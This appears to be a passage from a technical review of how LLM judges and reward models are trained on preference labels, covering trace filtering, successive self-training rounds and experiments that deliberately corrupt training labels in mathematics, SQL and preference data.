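For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro merged the comments of three human reviewers, so the reference has a basis other than the label. Merging makes one reviewer's mistake less likely to survive, especially since the prompt favours objective errors over matters of taste. But the prompt also tells the model to give the majority's verdict and to write in a single voice without mentioning the reviewers. This removes a dissenting reviewer's reasons, so the judge is trained on contested pairs as if only one side had reasons. The training set also included mathematics, code and general preference data with labels but no human comments, so many of its references came from the label alone.

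Lai and colleagues compared the meta-reward model's judgments with those of human annotators on 53 HelpSteer3 pairs. The judgments mostly matched, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90. But the annotators judged whether Qwen3-14B's reasoning was consistent with the reference, not whether the reference was right.

Gemini-3-Pro's own rate of 5.6% is somewhat suspect because the model graded its own reasoning against references in its own style. But GPT-5-thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had low rates, which style can't fully explain. Lai and colleagues take this agreement among strong models as a sign that good preference data has a fairly objective logic. It could also mean that strong models produce similar justifications once they have chosen the same response.

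### Can other checks catch a mislabelled pair?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, select traces by how probable the judge itself finds them:

$$R^* = \text{mean token probability of the reasoning} \times \text{mean token probability of the verdict}$$

Chen and colleagues score each trace that matches the label by the average probability of its tokens (words or parts of words), and keep the best one for each pair. They expect a direct, coherent argument to have a higher average probability than one that keeps changing course. Compared with choosing randomly among matching traces, this method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.9% to 82.1% for one model, from 84.1% to 84.9% for another and from 88.8% to 89.6% for a third.

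This check can't catch a mislabelled pair, because the label filter has already removed every trace with the right verdict. The check then selects the most fluent argument for the wrong response. It also favours arguments that fit the judge's habits, so if the judge has learned to prefer longer answers, a trace that cites length as a reason will score well.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) test in *RationalRewards* whether a rationale predicts the label. To train judges of generated images, they show a larger teacher model two images, the user's request and the human preference label. The teacher explains the preference under headings such as faithfulness to the text and visual quality. They then remove the label, show the teacher its own rationale and ask which image is better. They keep the rationale if the teacher recovers the label, which happens about 72% of the time.

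Showing the teacher the labels helped. On one test of image preferences, judges trained on the filtered rationales scored 64.2%, while judges of the same size trained on the teacher's unaided opinions scored 57.4%. On a test of image editing, the scores were 80.1% and 62.8%.

The test mostly rejects rationales that are vague or that ignore the label. Each rationale names a winner under every heading, so the teacher can recover the label by counting winners, even if the descriptions of the images are false. The test removes a mislabelled pair only if the teacher argues for the better image despite the hint. Some of the 28% of rationales that were rejected may be such cases, but *Faithful or Fabricated?* found that models usually followed misleading labels.

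Human critiques can reveal labelling mistakes that an A/B label alone can't. If an annotator writes that a response ignored the word limit, anyone can check by counting the words. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses human critiques as a reward, but only after the verdict has matched the label, on the grounds that wrong verdicts almost always come with wrong critiques. This rule is reasonable if the labels are right, but on a mislabelled pair it withholds the reward from sound critiques and gives the highest reward to those that repeat the annotator's misreading.

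Both models judged critiques less accurately when they had no human critique for comparison. On 49 hand-checked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 73% of the time without one and 92% of the time when it could compare the main points with one. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is small, but it suggests that simply asking a model to assess the reasoning isn't enough.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, divide that assessment into smaller tasks. Their method, DeCert, scores each rationale in three ways:

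- **Soundness:** whether the evidence supports each claim and each conclusion follows from earlier claims. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- **Coverage:** whether the rationale addresses the important differences between the responses. A language model lists up to six of them without seeing the rationale, the verdict or the label.
- **Decision support:** whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, given the importance of each criterion.

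The quality score, Q, is the geometric mean of the three scores and ranges from 0 to 1. Because the mean multiplies the scores, covering many topics can't make up for false claims in a rationale.

DeCert improved the reasoning by several measures. Conclusions that didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, although in a quarter of points the judges still called a response correct without evidence. The judges also became more consistent when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. When the researchers changed an important fact in one response, one judge's rationale reflected the change 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%. This is better evidence than a polished explanation, but Sun and colleagues caution that it doesn't show the written reasons produced the verdict.

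Since Q doesn't use the label, it could in principle expose a wrong one. But the training procedure combines it with the label as follows:

$$Q_{\text{total}} = \frac{O + \lambda Q}{1+\lambda}, \qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

O is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Suppose λ is 0.5, and a mislabelled pair has one excellent rationale for the better response (Q = 0.9) and one terrible rationale for the labelled response (Q = 0.1). The excellent rationale scores 0.30 in total and the terrible one scores 0.70. Any judgment that matches the label outranks any that doesn't, so DPO trains the judge towards the terrible rationale. If none of the eight sampled judgments matches the label, the researchers discard the pair.

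About 3,000 of DeCert's 8,000 training contrasts avoid most of this danger. They come from pairs where every sampled judgment matched the label, and each sets the best rationale against the worst. The label is less likely to be wrong when every judgment agrees with it, and because both rationales reach the same verdict, the judge learns about the quality of the argument.

A developer could also use Q to look for wrong labels. They would compare the best rationale for each side before consulting the label, then send the pair to a person if the side the label rejects has a much stronger rationale. This would work best for factual errors and violated instructions. It would miss biases that the scoring models share with the annotators, and both sides might score well on a contested pair.

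## Do judges get better or worse over successive rounds?

In most published experiments, judges improve over successive rounds, and most of the gain comes early. But few of these experiments use human preference labels. Some researchers build pairs in which one response should be worse, and others take labels from a model's own votes. In the closest published test with human labels, the judge improved a lot in the first round and only slightly after that.

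### The same labels can lead up or down

Mahan and colleagues ran three rounds on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, with an 8B Llama model as the judge. The table shows the judge's agreement with held-out UltraFeedback labels and its accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark built from other sources. Each verdict is a majority vote over 32 traces.

| Training method | UltraFeedback, rounds 1, 2, 3 | RewardBench, rounds 1, 2, 3 |
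|---|---|---|
| Supervised, judge's own traces | 68.6, 67.7, 67.4 | 77.3, 77.6, 77.1 |
| Supervised, first traces from a 70B Llama | 70.5, 70.1, 69.6 | 77.1, 68.8, 63.4 |
| Supervised, first traces from GPT-4 | 62.9, 68.6, 71.7 | 69.6, 75.6, 78.3 |
| DPO, judge's own traces | 71.3, 73.0, 73.6 | 81.3, 81.9, 82.6 |
| Rationalisation | 73.1, 73.6, 73.2 | 75.8, 71.9, 69.5 |

Supervised training on the judge's own traces did not raise its agreement with the UltraFeedback labels above the untrained judge's 67.8%. If 20% of the labels were wrong, 67.8% agreement would mean the judge was right about 80% of the time. The recurrence for repeated filtering predicts that one round of training on every trace whose verdict matched the label would then raise agreement to about 76%. Real supervised training apparently changes verdicts on new pairs far less than the recurrence assumes, which would slow both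 learning and the spread of errors.

Wrong labels alone can't explain why the three supervised runs had such different results, because the runs used the same labels and differed only in which model wrote the first round's traces. With GPT-4's traces, the judge started badly and improved. With traces from the larger Llama, the judge's RewardBench accuracy fell by almost 14 points while its agreement with UltraFeedback fell by only one, so a developer who tracked only agreement would have missed the drop in accuracy.

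Mahan and colleagues suspect that judges generalise poorly when they train on text unlike their own writing. This fits the weak start with GPT-4's traces, but not the run with the larger Llama's traces, in which accuracy fell in rounds two and three, after the judge had started writing its own.

Rationalisation also did well on UltraFeedback and badly elsewhere. On UltraInteract, a set of mathematics, code and logic problems, the rationalising judge's agreement with new labels rose from 85.1% to 90.8% over three rounds, while its RewardBench accuracy fell from 68.6% to 58.2%. The learning rate, rather than the hints, may have caused this fall. The researchers set it 20 times higher for this method than for the other supervised runs, and a high learning rate can make a model forget abilities it already had.

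### When researchers build the labels in

Wang and colleagues at Meta ran the loop twice, starting each time from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One run used constructed pairs, each with a real answer and an answer to a slightly different request, and the other used human ratings from HelpSteer2.

| Training labels and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
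| Constructed, RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| Human, RewardBench | 75.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 87.0 | not reported |
| Constructed, agreement with HelpSteer2 labels | 65.5 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| Constructed, agreement with people on MT-Bench | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 78.9 |

The judge trained on human labels did better in the first round, but it gained only 1.4 points over the next three, compared with 3.8 for the judge trained on constructed labels. Label noise could produce this pattern. Both runs kept one matching trace per pair, and with 15 samples per pair, theory predicts that a judge trained on noisy labels will improve sharply and then level off.

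The two datasets differ in other ways, though. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs, while the constructed set began with 20,582 requests that call for reasoning. The researchers also derived the human labels from ratings rather than direct choices between responses. They computed a weighted total of five ratings for each response, with verbosity counting against it, and treated the response with the higher total as preferred. Some of the "human" preferences therefore depend on the weights.

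The average also combines gains and losses. Over four rounds, the accuracy of the judge trained on human labels fell from 97.6% to 94.1% on RewardBench's easier chat questions but rose from 58.9% to 77.2% on the harder ones. With constructed labels, agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, barely changed over five rounds. Gains on one benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a judge agrees with people more often in general.

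Later rounds can help because the judge sees more pairs or because it learns from traces written by a better judge. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, EvalPlanner, writes a plan for evaluating the responses and then carries it out. They constructed the labels either by Wang and colleagues' method or by pairing right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

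After supervised training and DPO on 5,000 pairs, EvalPlanner scored 92.3% on RewardBench. A second round of DPO on 17,000 new pairs, with traces from the retrained judge, raised the score to 93.9%. Training on all 22,000 pairs in a single round gave only 92.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from the new traces, although the comparison covers only two rounds.

The longest run comes from Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*. One model, the Challenger, writes difficult tasks, another, the Solver, answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The judge outputs a number without written reasoning, so there are no traces to filter. In each round, it trains on new pairs with two kinds of constructed label:

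- The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because training rewards the Solver for good answers and the Challenger only for hard tasks.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than the Solver's single attempt at the whole task.

The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while two comparison methods got worse after two rounds. Updating the judge also worked better than leaving it fixed. Some of the labels are probably wrong, because the Challenger will sometimes write the better answer. In theory, learning should continue despite these errors, as long as wrong labels are a minority and the pairs are new.

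However, the ten-round result mainly measures the Solver's answers, not the judge's accuracy. The judge also started as a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, already trained on a lot of preference data.

### Checking both response orders

Judges often favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second, so they can match a label because of where the preferred response appeared. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, therefore show the judge each pair in both orders. They keep the pair only if the judge picks the preferred response both times, so a judge that always picks the first response never passes.

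The test also removes some wrong labels. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20% of labels are wrong and the judge is right 75% of the time. If only one match is required, 7.7% of the surviving traces have the wrong verdict. Requiring a match in both orders lowers this to 2.7% if the two verdicts are independent, because a wrong label then passes only when the judge makes the same mistake twice. However, only 46% of pairs pass, compared with 65% when one match is required.

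Requiring the judge to match the label in both answer orders doesn't help with biases that don't depend on order. A judge that prefers longer answers will prefer them in either position, so if annotators share that preference, the wrong label passes both times. Sampling many traces in each order and accepting any match would undo most of the requirement's benefit, because nearly every mislabelled pair would eventually pass.

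In EvalPlanner, Saha and colleagues sample 20 traces per pair in each response order, 40 in total, and build DPO contrasts within each order separately. The judge trains on examples in both orders, but a pair can enter the training set even if the judge's verdicts differ between orders.

Lin and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to judge responses about images. For open-ended requests, the model describes an image and then writes a second version of the description with errors added. For example, in a description of a city skyline, it changed a busy downtown with skyscrapers to a quiet suburb with colonial buildings. The label favours the original description. In each round, the researchers continued training the previous round's judge on the reasoning traces that passed the label filter.

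| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 0.383 | 0.452 | 0.521 | 0.488 | 0.538 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 0.304 | 0.362 | 0.529 | 0.426 | 0.514 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, overall | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.521 | 0.538 | 0.539 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, safety | 0.317 | 0.289 | 0.304 | 0.307 | 0.329 |

The first VL-RewardBench score is below the 0.5 that guessing would give on a simple two-way choice, so part of the gain may come from correcting a systematic bias. The drop in round three comes mostly from hallucination questions, which test whether the judge notices details that aren't in the image. Accuracy on those questions recovered in the next round, so the drop may have been ordinary variation between training runs. The researchers also used these two benchmarks to decide when to stop training, which slightly inflates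 the final scores.

Progress was uneven here too. Safety scores hardly changed, probably because none of the constructed pairs contained harmful content. Within Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on one set of questions but fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on a set of captions for more varied images.

### Learning from the model's own votes

For questions with short answers, Lin and colleagues labeled responses by vote. The model answered each question 16 times, and if at least five answers were identical, the most common answer became the preferred response and a different answer, picked at random, became the rejected one. They also tried using the datasets' correct answers to choose the preferred response.

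Surprisingly, the voted labels worked better than the correct answers, by an average of 8.6% on visual reasoning and 9.5% on questions about images. One reason was that more traces survived the filter with voted labels. When the researchers cut the voted set to the same size, its advantage shrank but didn't disappear. They suggest spurious correctness as another reason, since a judge can pick the correct answer because of its style.

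How the two kinds of label select questions may also matter. The judge started out as the same model that cast the votes, so it tends to favor the voted answer. On a hard question that the model rarely answers correctly, a verdict for the correct answer is more likely to be a guess. Filtering with correct labels could therefore keep more lucky guesses, but voted labels are most likely to be wrong where the judge is wrong too.

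Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, let the judge vote on preference pairs directly and add a memory of its earlier decisions. On pass n, the label for a pair is

$$\hat{y}^{(n)} = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\hat{y}^{(i)}\right)$$

Each y_j is the verdict of one of K = 8 traces, written as −1 for the first response and +1 for the second. The other sum averages the pair's earlier labels. sgn keeps only the sign of the total, and if the total is zero, the pair gets no reward. Otherwise, traces that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get −1. Matching traces also get a small bonus if their critiques resemble the others in the group.

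The memory makes labels stable but early mistakes hard to correct. If all the earlier labels agree, even a unanimous vote against them only brings the total to zero, so the label can't reverse until a later pass.

This method raised an eight-billion-parameter judge's average score on five benchmarks from 70.9 to 73.5. Training on human labels with GRPO gave 72.5, and an existing method that uses majority votes without memory gave 71.7. Liang and colleagues attribute the majority-vote method's smaller gain to growing bias in its labels late in training. When they removed the memory from their own method, the judge scored 70.4, slightly worse than before training. Without memory, the bonus for similar critiques may reinforce mistakes that the traces share.

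Without the bonus, ConsistRM scored 72.2, just below training on human labels. The judge's own labels were therefore about as useful as the human ones, and the bonus accounts for the full method's advantage over training on human labels. The researchers also used human labels to choose the training pairs, starting with HelpSteer3 and dropping every pair on which all eight traces matched the human label.

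The agreement between ConsistRM's labels and the human labels rose from 80.25% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. These figures are surprisingly high, since Gemini-3-Pro agreed with only 78.1% of HelpSteer3's labels in tests by Lai and colleagues, and dropping the unanimous matches should have left harder pairs. The figures may leave out pairs where the votes and the memory cancelled each other out.

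Liang and colleagues also retrained the judge after removing the labels that contradicted human ones, about 9.5% of the data late in training. The average score went from 73.5 to 73.3, so those labels did no measurable harm. This is evidence that a modest number of wrong labels needn't ruin a judge, but the human labels may have been wrong in some of these cases.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, use a riskier loop in which one model writes arguments for another model's guesses. They first train a "preference-proving" model on about 40,000 human-labelled pairs with written feedback. Given a pair and a label, it argues that the label is right. It writes arguments for a million labelled pairs, which train the first version of the judge. Three rounds of self-training follow, each with half a million new, unlabelled pairs:

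1. The judge predicts which response is better.
2. The proving model writes an argument for that prediction.
3. The researchers add the arguments to the earlier data and retrain the judge.

This amounts to rationalisation with the judge's own guess as the hint. When the guess is wrong, the judge trains on a polished argument for the wrong answer. The researchers warn that such errors can spread from round to round. To limit this, they take a majority vote over several predictions and drop those with low confidence, but mistakes made with high confidence remain in the training data.

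They also sample several arguments for each label and favour those that are much more probable given the pair and its label than without them. This penalises arguments that would suit almost any pair, but an argument that cites specific details in favour of the worse response can still score well.

The finished eight-billion-parameter judge scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, a test of sensitivity to small differences in content and style. A judge trained on the same labelled data without this procedure scored 79.2%. Most of the improvement had come by the end of the first of three self-training rounds. A final stage of training on human-labelled pairs may have corrected some errors, so the final score doesn't show how accurate the judge's guesses were during self-training.

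### What does a rising retention rate show?

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the share of training data that passed the filter (retention) rose from 19% to 43% over the rounds, which they describe as a sign that the judge improved. The benchmark scores support this, but higher retention alone wouldn't, because a judge that learns the labels' mistakes also passes the filter more often.

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and compare two judges by the share of single traces that match:

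| | Judge that learned to judge well | Judge that learned some label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on correctly labelled pairs | 95% | 85% |
| Right verdicts on mislabelled pairs | 95% | 55% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 79% |
| Retention | 77% | 77% |

Retention can also rise for reasons that have little to do with judging. If Lin and colleagues' filter had used one trace in each order, a judge guessing at random would have passed 25% of the time. A starting rate of 19% would then suggest that the judge often favoured one position or failed to give a usable verdict. Some of the increase may come from the judge no longer doing so.

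Reading the traces gives better evidence. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the researchers found the reasoning from later rounds better in 11 and the reasoning from earlier rounds better in two. That difference is unlikely to be chance, though the sample is very small.

Developers could also treat high retention as a warning. A perfect judge matches only the correct labels, so its retention on single traces would be 1 − ε, or 80% if 20% of labels are wrong. If retention rises above the share of labels that are plausibly correct, the judge has probably learned some of the errors. A rate of 43% is far below any likely share of correct labels, so it isn't a warning sign. This check doesn't apply when developers draw many traces and keep any match.

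A judge that has memorised labels will match them more often on pairs it has trained on, so comparing retention on reused and new pairs from the same source would help detect memorisation. Biases the judge shares with the labels, such as a preference for longer responses, would raise retention on both kinds of pair, so detecting them requires a separate set of pairs whose labels experts have checked carefully.

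### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have deliberately flipped human preference labels in this loop and followed the judge over several rounds. The HelpSteer2 run comes closest, but its labels contain an unknown number of errors, and there is no cleaner version of the data for comparison. ConsistRM tested removing labels that disagreed with people, but the judge had produced those labels.

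A direct test would train three copies of one judge on the same pairs. One copy would get carefully checked labels, another would get labels flipped at random, and the third would get the same number of flips concentrated on pairs where the worse response is longer. Researchers would measure accuracy after each round on correctly labelled training pairs, mislabelled training pairs and new pairs. If errors compound, the accuracy gap between the copies should widen each round. Experiments in mathematics, where researchers can corrupt an answer key and still know the right answers, already come much closer to this design.

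## What happens when training labels are deliberately corrupted?

When researchers corrupt a minority of the training labels, models usually keep improving, though by less than they would with correct labels. How much less depends heavily on which wrong labels the researchers choose. Most of these experiments train models on mathematics, science or database problems, where an answer key lets researchers count the errors. The experiments don't involve judges, but they also reward the model for matching a label.

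### Can models learn from random rewards?

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, improved even when its rewards were unrelated to its answers. *Checking the Checkers* puts the gain at 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Training on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong also produced large gains. If these results held generally, label errors would hardly matter.

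Later work suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen the MATH-500 benchmark during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. Almost any further training might therefore have helped the Qwen model recall the answers. On a new benchmark without this problem, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that incorrect rewards also raised the scores of the newer Qwen3-8B, but not those of Llama or OLMo models of similar size.

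Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the evidence as conflicting, because random rewards in some experiments gave no consistent improvement or made reasoning worse. Still, a gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a model can tolerate bad labels.

Experiments that flip only some of the rewards are more informative. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50% it learned nothing, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%. Plesner and colleagues found that errors did less damage when they were concentrated in whole groups of answers. Reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within two points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards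 lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

A likely reason is that GRPO standardises rewards within each group of answers. If all eight answers in a group are right, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. Reversing only one gives that answer a standardised reward of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38, so the model learns to avoid a correct answer. A wrong preference label reverses every reward in the group, so it does harm only when the judge's verdicts are split.

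### What if every wrong answer is really wrong?

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 answers from the wrong answer key in Shao and colleagues' experiment and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software hadn't recognised a correct answer in an unfamiliar format.

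The researchers had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used software and another GPT-5 model to find matches among the supposedly wrong answers. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems, and found no mistakes in a final hand check of 100 examples.

After this cleaning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on wrong answers than when trained on right ones. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box worked as well as training on wrong answers, or better. Partial corruption also reduced accuracy, by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong. The loss rose steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were wrong.

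The damage grew during training. The model trained with only wrong answers reached its best average performance after about 200 updates and then got worse, while the model trained with correct answers improved until about 600. When half the answers were wrong, accuracy on AIME began to fall after about 400 updates. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model trained repeatedly on wrong labels can improve at first and then decline.

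Zhu and Kang attribute the decline to confirmation bias. The model had generated the wrong answers itself, so it already tended to produce them. During training, it earned 149% more reward from the wrong answer key than from the correct one. Its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next words, was 9% lower on average. In their account, easy rewards for familiar mistakes made the model less likely to explore better solutions.

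Other measurements fit this account. With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong answers did better than the untrained model, but with several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower. Its responses were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME, compared with 1,343 after training on correct answers.

Confirmation bias can't explain all the harm, though. The researchers also used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answer labels, which the model had no particular tendency to produce. Accuracy fell to 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. When almost no answers earn a reward, an accidental match has a large effect. If one of 16 answers matches the label, GRPO gives it a standardised reward of 3.87, however poor its reasoning.

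With 50% of the training answers wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO, including one designed for noisy rewards and given the true error rate. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. The noise correction assumes that errors don't depend on the question, but with a fixed answer key they do.

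### Do human errors cause similar harm?

Zhu and Kang also tested real annotation errors, using BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases. Each question comes with a human-written query in the database language SQL. Ambiguous wording and complicated databases make these queries easy to get wrong. The researchers checked 600 training examples and corrected 372 (62%).

The researchers trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions of the data. A model earned a reward when its query returned the same result as the recorded query. On a separately corrected test set, the models trained on the original data scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected data. The noise correction didn't reliably help here either.

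These errors resemble mistaken preference labels more closely than artificial errors do, because people made them, often on ambiguous questions. But the results come from an unusually bad dataset, and each model was trained on it for ten passes. The loss from a dataset with 10% or 20% errors could be much smaller.

### Why did another experiment find more robustness?

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and replaced some of the correct answers with wrong ones. With up to 30% of answers wrong, performance in most settings stayed close to that of models trained on clean data. Qwen models still benefited from training on mathematics and science when 70% of answers were wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles,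 got worse once 50% were wrong.

The two experiments used similar wrong answers, but several other parts of their designs differed. Rahman and colleagues sampled 96 responses to each selected problem and used the model's most common wrong answer as the new label, so the model could easily produce these answers too.

| | Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen (1.5B to 7B) and Llama (3B and 8B) |
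| Check on wrong answers | Extra checks by models and people | Rejected by the automatic checker |
| Choice of problems | Built from the model's wrong answers | Solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts |
| Problems | 12,769 with wrong answers | 2,048 |
| Updates | About 600 | 496 |
| Passes through the data | 3 | About 15 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL penalty | None | Small |

Some of the answers that Rahman and colleagues inserted as wrong may have been correct, because the team relied on an automatic checker much like the one that had missed correct answers in the earlier dataset. If 16.4% of the replacements were correct, a nominal error rate of 70% would be about 59%. Their filter probably reduced this mislabeling, since it removed questions on which the model never matched the original key. Correct answers mislabeled as wrong could therefore explain part of the difference, but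 probably not all of it.

The filter also kept only problems that the model could sometimes solve. When a label was right, some attempts were therefore likely to earn a reward, which gave correct labels a better chance of outweighing wrong ones. The lower learning rate and the KL penalty limited how far the model could move from its starting point. Memorisation from repeated data seems less likely to explain the gap, because the more robust models saw each problem about five times as often.

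The model family matters. Llama earned almost the same training reward on mathematics no matter how many of the answers it trained on were wrong, but its test performance got worse. It apparently learned the wrong answers nearly as easily as the right ones. In tests with correct labels, Llama also reached its maximum reward sooner than Qwen, and its written reasoning supported its answers less often than Qwen's did.

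To test whether earlier training could change this, Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions that included the reasoning. The model improved even with 70% of answers wrong. With the same worked solutions but without the mathematical text, it did not meaningfully improve at that noise level. Fixed differences between the Llama and Qwen architectures are therefore an unlikely explanation, and the result suggests that a model's earlier training affects how well it tolerates wrong labels.

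The researchers also used different standards of robustness. Zhu and Kang treat any measurable loss as evidence of harm, while Rahman and colleagues ask whether performance stays close to clean training or whether the model still improves. A three-point loss can therefore count as harm under the first standard and robustness under the second. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points on MATH-500 from training on eight correctly labelled problems, so a three-point loss would remove about a tenth of that gain. The small Llama model gained 10.8 points, so the same loss would remove more than a quarter.

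The findings therefore agree more closely than the papers' conclusions suggest, at least when no more than 30% of answers are wrong. Above 30%, the outcome depends on the model and the subject.

### Does it matter whether the model can give the wrong answer?

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of deliberately corrupted labels. They call a wrong label inactive if the model never produces it and active if the model can. An inactive label only wastes a training problem, because the model never earns a reward for matching it, but an active label rewards the model for a mistake.

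They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. The inactive labels were text the model was very unlikely to write, and the active labels were wrong answers it gave during training. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Labels wrong | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
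|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the model averaged 24.8 in mathematics and 27.7 in the other subjects. With 90% inactive labels, it still improved a lot, although only 80 problems had usable answers. With 90% active labels, it ended with lower scores than it had before training.

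The differences in mathematics are small between 30% and 70% noise, and the scores with inactive labels don't fall steadily, so some of the variation may be chance. The gap in other subjects is more consistent. Active labels were unusually damaging in this experiment because the researchers took them from the model's current answers. A model can become less likely to give a fixed wrong answer from an answer key as it improves, but these labels were updated to match mistakes it was still making.

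Early in training, accuracy rose at a similar rate on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. Later, the correctly labelled ones kept improving and the others fell behind. Yang and colleagues explain the early progress by transfer between problems: learning to solve one correctly labelled problem makes the right answer more likely on others. In their model, right answers gain ground on mislabelled problems if the share of wrong labels is below

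$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the training signal from correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and γ measures transfer between them. If the two signals are equally strong and a problem's effect on itself counts as 1, the threshold is γ/(1 + γ). Full transfer (γ = 1) gives a threshold of 50%, and half as much (γ = 0.5) gives 33%. The formula applies to early training, and its assumptions may not hold once the model has learned most of the correctly labelled problems.

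### What happens to reward models that write no reasoning?

Scalar reward models are closer to judges in that they learn from preference pairs, but they score each response without writing any reasoning. In the usual design, called a Bradley–Terry model, the logistic function turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 0% to 50% of the pairs. The reward margin, which is the average difference in score between the two responses, shrank at much lower swap rates than accuracy did. It halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa, a small language model, and 32.6% for the larger Gemma-2-2B.

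Randomly swapping a small share of labels should make a Bradley–Terry model less confident without changing which response it ranks higher. Suppose 90% of labels on some type of pair favour the better response. The best-fitting margin is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. After random swaps on 16% of pairs, about 77% of labels favour that response, and the margin falls to 1.2. Developers could miss a similar decline in a judge if they score only its majority vote, since the better response can keep winning while fewer and fewer of the judge's traces choose it.

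Swapping half the labels removed from the data all information about which response people preferred. The model still came to rely more on response length, even though the labels were swapped without regard to it. The correlation between its scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a Llama-based reward model on HelpSteer2's seven grades, which run from −3 to 3, and replaced some of the grades with random ones. If the original grade clearly favoured one response, a random grade reverses that preference three times in seven, gives a tie once in seven, and favours the same response three times in seven. The share of preferences reversed was therefore less than half the share of grades replaced.

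| Grades replaced | Clear preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

With an ordinary A/B label, a random replacement would be wrong half the time, so replacing 25% of labels would give a flip rate of 12.5%.

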